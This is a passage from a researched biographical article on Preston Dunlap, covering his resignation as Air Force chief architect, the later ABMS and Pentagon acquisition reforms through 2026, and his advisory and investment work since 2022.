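Dunlap's argument is incomplete, because a military can trail its own country's technology companies and still be ahead of its rivals. To show that the United States was losing its edge, he would also have had to compare the Pentagon with the Chinese armed forces, and neither Bloomberg nor Hill reports that he did.

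He also told Bloomberg that the government must be braver about testing technologies that might fail at first, from hypersonic weapons to AI algorithms. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had complained the week before of "real resistance" in Congress to technical approaches that might fail. The committees' main objection to ABMS, however, had been that the Air Force had no defined way to buy what succeeded.

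In the press accounts of the memo and the two interviews, Dunlap does not discuss the safety or reliability of military AI. His remark about failure concerned tests, and a failed test can expose a fault before anyone depends on the system. Welcoming failed tests is compatible with either strict or loose standards for using AI in combat, and Dunlap did not say which he preferred.

### Reactions and other resignations

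Flournoy called Dunlap's departure "a loss" and said the Pentagon should look for a similarly "entrepreneurial" replacement. But she also said it was "way too hard" for the department to bring in new companies at scale. This limits what Dunlap's record can prove, because a determined official with a powerful sponsor may bring in new firms, but the next official has to start again unless the rules change too. Flournoy co-founded WestExec, the consulting firm where Dunlap later became a senior adviser, so she may not have been impartial.

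Asked on 19 April whether he would replace Dunlap, Kendall said, "I'm looking at that." He wanted a post with more power over the overall design, and named Project Overmatch, the Navy's counterpart to ABMS, as a possible model. Its leader, Rear Admiral Doug Small, also ran a command that oversaw more than 150 Navy programmes, Breaking Defense reported. Small could therefore direct many of the offices whose equipment he was trying to connect, while Dunlap had mostly had to persuade the equivalent offices.

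Reporters compared Dunlap's exit with two others. One was Chaillan's, in September 2021, which he also announced on LinkedIn. He objected to the Pentagon putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no relevant experience in charge of cloud computing and security projects for millions of users. Kendall said the service was addressing some of Chaillan's concerns. Lieutenant General Duke Richardson, the service's senior military acquisition officer, doubted that it put the wrong people in charge and told reporters he was not sure Chaillan had raised anything new, according to Air Force Magazine.

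David Spirk, the Defense Department's outgoing chief data officer, told Bloomberg in April 2022 that the Pentagon had to move faster to counter adversaries who were building military tools with AI and quantum science.

All three wanted faster modernisation, but some were more pessimistic than others. Chaillan told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the contest was already over. Dunlap thought the Pentagon could still catch up, and Roza singled out his memo for its detailed list of remedies. Because three senior officials made similar complaints, Dunlap's are harder to attribute to personal frustration, although all three described the bureaucracy from a similar position.

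### What replaced the chief architect

Kendall did not fill the post. In September 2022 he created a programme office for Command, Control, Communications and Battle Management (C3BM) under Brigadier General Luke Cropsey. This was the third change in who ran purchasing for ABMS, according to Breaking Defense's *With a new office, Air Force revamps ABMS acquisition… again* (2022).

In the U.S. Air Force's *Brig Gen Cropsey Background Briefing Transcript*, Cropsey explained that Kendall had deliberately put him in charge of both the architecture, which Dunlap's office had set, and the ABMS purchases, which the Rapid Capabilities Office had run. Under Cropsey, Bryan Tipton took over as chief architect and was also chief systems engineer, so that the person who drew up the overall design would also have a say in the products.

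Cropsey traced the difficulty to a planning system Robert McNamara built in the 1960s. In the Vietnam era, a pilot with a bomb could find and hit a target without help, so it made sense to write requirements, budgets and contracts for one aircraft at a time. When a satellite finds the target, a command post chooses the response, and a third unit fires, a decision about any one of them can affect the others. In AFCEA's *Illuminating the Department of the Air Force Battle Network*, Cropsey said his authority over architecture extended to seven or eight other programme executive officers. This partly fixed the weakness GAO had found in Dunlap's post.

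It did not quickly produce a working network. The office began with about 200 staff and $250 million, and by August 2025 it had absorbed other programmes and grown to thousands of employees and a budget in the billions. That month Cropsey conceded that there had been "too much talk and not enough action" on command and control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Big IT Programs Need 'Course Correction,' General Says*. Miyi Chung, a technical director at the Pentagon's communications agency, said regional commands were building their own versions because nobody had delivered a common one.

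Cropsey had far more money, staff and authority than Dunlap, but the common network still did not exist after three years. So Dunlap's lack of power, though a handicap, cannot be the whole reason ABMS struggled.

### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

On 7 November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of acquisition at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Its guiding principle is "speed to capability", according to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm that advises contractors. Much of the overhaul resembles "flip the acquisition script". Officials are to look for commercial solutions before paying for new development, according to the law firm Wiley's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025). The newsletter *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System* lists incentives for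 private capital among the main changes.

Hegseth also adopted versions of two more of Dunlap's remedies. Dunlap had wanted the Pentagon to hire several companies at once, and programmes must now keep at least two qualified suppliers for critical parts through initial production, unless the service's acquisition chief grants a waiver. Dunlap had also called for open architecture, and the overhaul adds a practical test of whether an outside company can develop, test and install a replacement module by itself. A presentation by Aerospace Corporation (2026) describes both rules.

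Portfolio acquisition executives will replace the programme executive officers. According to Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025), each will run a group of related programmes and be able to trade one requirement against another and waive technical standards not set in law. The new role is closer to what Kendall wanted in 2022 than to the post Dunlap held. The head of C3BM now has the new title. The services have two years to move their major programmes into the portfolios, so it is too early to judge whether the new structure works.

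The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. Its premise resembles Dunlap's 2022 complaint that the military was slow to adopt what American companies had already built. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He calls for projects in which "failure accelerates learning", continuous experiments that put AI in operators' hands, and feedback within days. He also requires open, modular designs and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules not set in law.

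One provision gives the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, where Dunlap used to work, the new job of reviewing the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. Dunlap wanted large experiments with new technology, but he did not propose that penalty.

These similarities are not evidence that Dunlap influenced Hegseth, because many people had been recommending the same things for years. In 1994 Congress told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products, and from 2019 it required open, modular designs in major new programmes.

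Other parts of the AI strategy have no equivalent in Dunlap's reported 2022 statements. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a bigger risk for the military than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He also ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", and told the department to use models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Dunlap had asked the Pentagon to buy more from commercial AI companies, but had not said what limits those companies should be able to set.

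## Arkenstone Ventures and advisory work since 2022

When Dunlap resigned in April 2022, he planned to start a space software company that would work with satellites, data and artificial intelligence, according to the Bloomberg interview printed in The Japan Times (2022). He seems to have dropped the plan, since none of his later biographies mentions such a company. Instead he founded Arkenstone Ventures, which advises technology companies and helps them find larger investors.

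Dunlap told the podcast host Miller in 2023 that he set up Arkenstone Ventures when he left the Air Force, but gave no date. The earliest dated mention is from 8 December 2022, when the security company ZeroEyes (2022) called him the firm's founder, so he probably started it within eight months of resigning. By February 2023, he was on the programme of a satellite industry conference as the firm's chief executive and founder, according to SmallSat Show's *Preston C. Dunlap*.

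The name comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit*, in which the Arkenstone is a great jewel that dwarves dug from the heart of a mountain. Dunlap told Miller that the heart of a society's progress is where technology, commerce and national security meet. He also meant the name as a reminder that founders need conviction, because without it they give up or change direction too early when people oppose them. Tolkien names are common in the business, and two of the best-known American defence technology companies, Palantir and Anduril, have them.

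### What the firm does

Dunlap thought that investors, the Pentagon and Congress were doing a "decent" job, by historical standards, of getting new defence companies started. He believed the trouble came later, when a company with a working product had to deliver it quickly and in large numbers.

Different investors fund these stages. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and expect many of them to fail. Growth equity firms put larger sums into companies that already have a product and customers, while private equity firms often buy whole businesses. A start-up that has spent its venture money needs one of these larger investors, or a big contract, to build a factory.

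One half of Arkenstone works directly with companies in fields such as autonomy, AI, space, aviation and transport, advising them on products and strategy. The other half works with private equity and growth equity firms to bring more money to companies that have outgrown their early backers. Dunlap said he worked with everyone from people with little more than an idea to large public companies.

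It is unclear how much of its own money Arkenstone invests. In another 2023 interview, with the Federal News Network presenter Eric White, Dunlap described the first half of the business as "consulting and strategic advice". He told Miller that the money for a company might be available "internally", or come from the government or outside investors, but did not say whose money he meant by "internally".

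Neither the two interviews nor Dunlap's biographies identify a fund, a company in which Arkenstone holds a stake or a return on any investment. Private firms generally don't have to publish this information, but some do. Lavrock, a five-person firm in Virginia that also backs national security technology, disclosed that it had raised nearly $100 million towards a $125 million fund, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Juliane Gallina Left the CIA for Venture Capital*. Without comparable figures for Arkenstone, outsiders cannot judge how well Dunlap picks companies, or even whether he is mainly an investor or a consultant.

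### How he chooses companies

Dunlap has explained his method in more detail than his results. He told Miller that he starts by dividing a field into markets and ranking the companies in each. For a company that photographs the Earth from orbit, he would ask how sensitive its sensors are, how long they last, how wide a strip of ground they cover, what intellectual property the company owns and what the whole system costs. He would then compare the company on these points with its rivals and with whatever customers already use.

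The Pentagon carries out a formal version of this exercise, called an analysis of alternatives, before major purchases. Dunlap said that it often takes a long time and that an investor can do the same thing quickly. The investor's version is close to the work he did as a budget analyst, but it covers companies instead of ships and missiles.

He next looks at whether the team can turn a good idea into a working product. His questions depend on the company's size. A new start-up may only have to finish its first product. A company that has been winning $20 million contracts and wants one worth $10 billion needs suppliers, production lines and managers on a scale it has never had.

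Finally, he wants to know whether the company is solving a problem that "somebody cares about and will pay for". This is hard in defence because the pilot who wants a new radio does not write the requirement, set the budget or sign the contract. Dunlap called the people who do these jobs a "confusing morass of customers".

There is little new in the outline, since most investors ask about the product, the team and the market. Dunlap's advantage, if he has one, is in judging the market. Someone who helped build the Pentagon's five-year plan should know which office could add a purchase to it and be quicker to notice when an enthusiastic user has no money.

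He also thinks investors divide technology too narrowly. A fund that specialises in semiconductors may value a faster chip for its use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The fund might overlook a second market, because the same chip could also let a small satellite or drone process its own sensor data.

### Do defence start-ups still stall?

Private money has become much easier for defence start-ups to find since Dunlap set up the firm. Investors put $39.9 billion into them worldwide in the first three quarters of 2025, more than in any of the previous three full years, according to PitchBook figures reported by The Wall Street Journal. Anduril raised $2.5 billion that June. The leading companies can get growth money, but the worldwide total doesn't measure how much reached the lesser-known firms that Dunlap wanted to help.

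His argument holds up better on the government's side. In September 2026 the Space Force created an office to move new technology from industry into military use. Erich Hernandez-Baquero, the Air Force Department's assistant secretary for space acquisition, said it would be "100% focused on that valley of death", according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force creates office to accelerate innovative tech acquisition* (2026). *Air Force Creates Space Technology Portfolio Executive Role* (Vance, 2026) reports that the department calls the office's head the space technology portfolio executive.

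This was ten months after Hegseth announced his overhaul of Pentagon purchasing. Officials in Dunlap's old department evidently still considered the problem serious enough to need its own executive. Hernandez-Baquero said the office would be a "peer" of the new portfolio acquisition executives. That is a stronger position than Dunlap had as chief architect, but if a product belongs in one of those executives' programmes, that executive may still have to find the money for it.

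Some obstacles arise before a company can compete at all. A firm that wants to handle sensitive defence information must first earn a cybersecurity certificate, which the Pentagon estimates will cost a small contractor close to $490,000 over three years. Fewer than 90 assessors in the country could award it when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the shortage in July, four months before mandatory enforcement was due to begin. A large contractor can spread the cost over many contracts, but a start-up may have to pay it before knowing whether its first prototype will lead to a sale. More investment would help start-ups pay for certification but would not relieve the shortage of assessors.

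SiliconANGLE's article was about Arkenstone Defense, a start-up led by Peter Dixon that handles this paperwork for other companies. It is a different business from Dunlap's, despite the similar name.

A few newer companies have won very large contracts. In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. But Palantir was 22 years old by then, and in 2016 it had sued the Army for the chance to compete for an intelligence system. Its success shows that a newer company can win such contracts, and how much time and money it may need to do so. To know whether other companies' chances have improved, one would have to count the prototypes that gained a place in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. The investment totals and the creation of a new office are not enough to tell.

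### Board and advisory roles

Much of Dunlap's documented work since 2022 has been advising companies that sell to the government or want to. ZeroEyes appointed him as a strategic adviser in December 2022. Its software searches video from existing security cameras for visible guns, and a person checks each detection before the company sends an alert. ZeroEyes said that local staff receive an image of the suspect and the location within three to five seconds of the software detecting a gun. This figure doesn't measure how often the software misses a gun or mistakes something else for one.

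In May 2023 he became a strategic adviser to SOSi (2023), a private company founded in 1989 that provides engineering, intelligence and logistics services to government and commercial customers. Its chief technology officer, Kyle Fox, had also served in the Air Force's technology leadership, as its first chief software engineer. Fox said he valued Dunlap's experience with AI and data security.

The following month Dunlap joined the Federal Advisory Board of Merlin, which makes a system that flies ordinary fixed-wing aircraft without a human pilot. Merlin was then testing it on small Cessna Caravan cargo planes in New Zealand. It has since started adapting the system to the C-130J, a much larger military transport, for US Special Operations Command, and in 2026 it completed the preliminary design review, the stage before detailed design. Merlin dates from 2018, so even a company with a military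 customer and enough backing to plan a stock market listing can take eight years to get that far, partly because an autopilot for a large aircraft takes longer to prove safe than office software.

Dunlap took on a role at XTI Aerospace in 2025. The company was known for the TriFan 600, a planned business aircraft that would take off and land vertically. Dunlap had named vertical takeoff and landing among the technologies he found promising in 2023. The company has since moved into drones, and XTI Aerospace (2026) described itself in its November results as the parent company of Drone Nerds, a drone supplier.

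His most senior corporate post may be at Pixxel, where he is lead independent director, according to the SmallSat Show's 2024 biography. The holder of that title normally leads the board members who do not work for the company. Pixxel builds hyperspectral satellites, which record light in many narrow bands of colour, so they can distinguish crops, minerals or pollutants that look alike in an ordinary photograph. The same biography lists him as a senior external adviser to the consulting firm Bain & Company. The conference's 2023 biography mentions neither job, so he probably took both between early 2023 and early 2024.

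Dunlap is also a senior adviser at WestExec Advisors, the consulting firm that Michèle Flournoy co-founded. WestExec still listed him in September 2026, which makes this the best-confirmed of his current roles. The SmallSat Show listed his roles at Pixxel and Bain in 2025. The evidence for his roles at ZeroEyes, SOSi and Merlin is the announcement of each appointment. Companies rarely announce that an adviser has left, so some of these roles may have ended.

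These companies hired Dunlap partly for his knowledge of government. Mike Lahiff, the chief executive of ZeroEyes, expected him to help the company expand into "new government markets", and Merlin put him on a board concerned with federal business. Dunlap therefore has a commercial interest in what he recommends, because his clients would benefit if the Pentagon bought faster and bought more from commercial companies. He made the same case in his resignation memo, before any of these appointments, so his views did not come from them.

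### What he has said about AI and space

In both of his 2023 interviews, Dunlap treated AI mostly as a component of other machines. He told Miller that hardware tends to get "stuck in an era" and that regular software updates, including better autonomy, can keep an aircraft or satellite useful for longer. He told White that the military first valued commercial satellites as a backup in case it lost its own. Companies had since become sophisticated enough, he said, for AI to combine their images with the government's, so that an analyst could see both on one screen.

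Dunlap prefers the term "dual track" to "dual use" for products with both civilian and military customers. A dual-track company builds a business that can survive on commercial sales while also adapting its product for the government. He wanted the Pentagon to save its development money for things that only governments need. His example was hypersonic weapons, which he said he hoped would never become a commercial product.

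The approach makes sense for pictures of the Earth, which farmers and insurers also buy, and it makes a company less dependent on the Pentagon's budget cycle. It helps less when a firm's product has no civilian market, and those firms are the most exposed to the valley of death.

Dunlap was optimistic about space because launch prices had fallen. He told White that launching a kilogram had cost $25,000 to $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and cost about $2,000 on SpaceX's Falcon 9. He said the company's much larger Starship could reduce the price much further. He expected better communications to come next, because machines far from Earth need a way to exchange data. Autonomous systems could then work together to build things in orbit, and companies might run space "taxi" services. He presented this as a possibility that depended on investment and on governments agreeing on rules, and he gave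 no dates.

In the interview, Dunlap also named Joe Biden and Mike Pence as the two vice presidents for whom he had run exercises on the future of space earlier in his career. He suggested that one result was the creation of US Space Command, the military headquarters for operations in space. He did not say what the exercises had changed, and many officials and members of Congress were pressing for a stronger military organisation in space at the time.

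Dunlap later told Miller that slow delivery in the Air Force was more a symptom than the underlying problem. Across the Pentagon he had met purchasing teams who had never spoken to the people who would use their equipment and knew them only through a requirements document. He responded by replacing some programme managers, whom he described as managing a schedule, with product managers responsible for building something useful, and he gave some of those jobs to military operators. A start-up works fast because it will otherwise run out of money. The fixed four-month deadlines for his field exercises were meant to put some of the same pressure on government teams, if only through the embarrassment of turning up with nothing to show.
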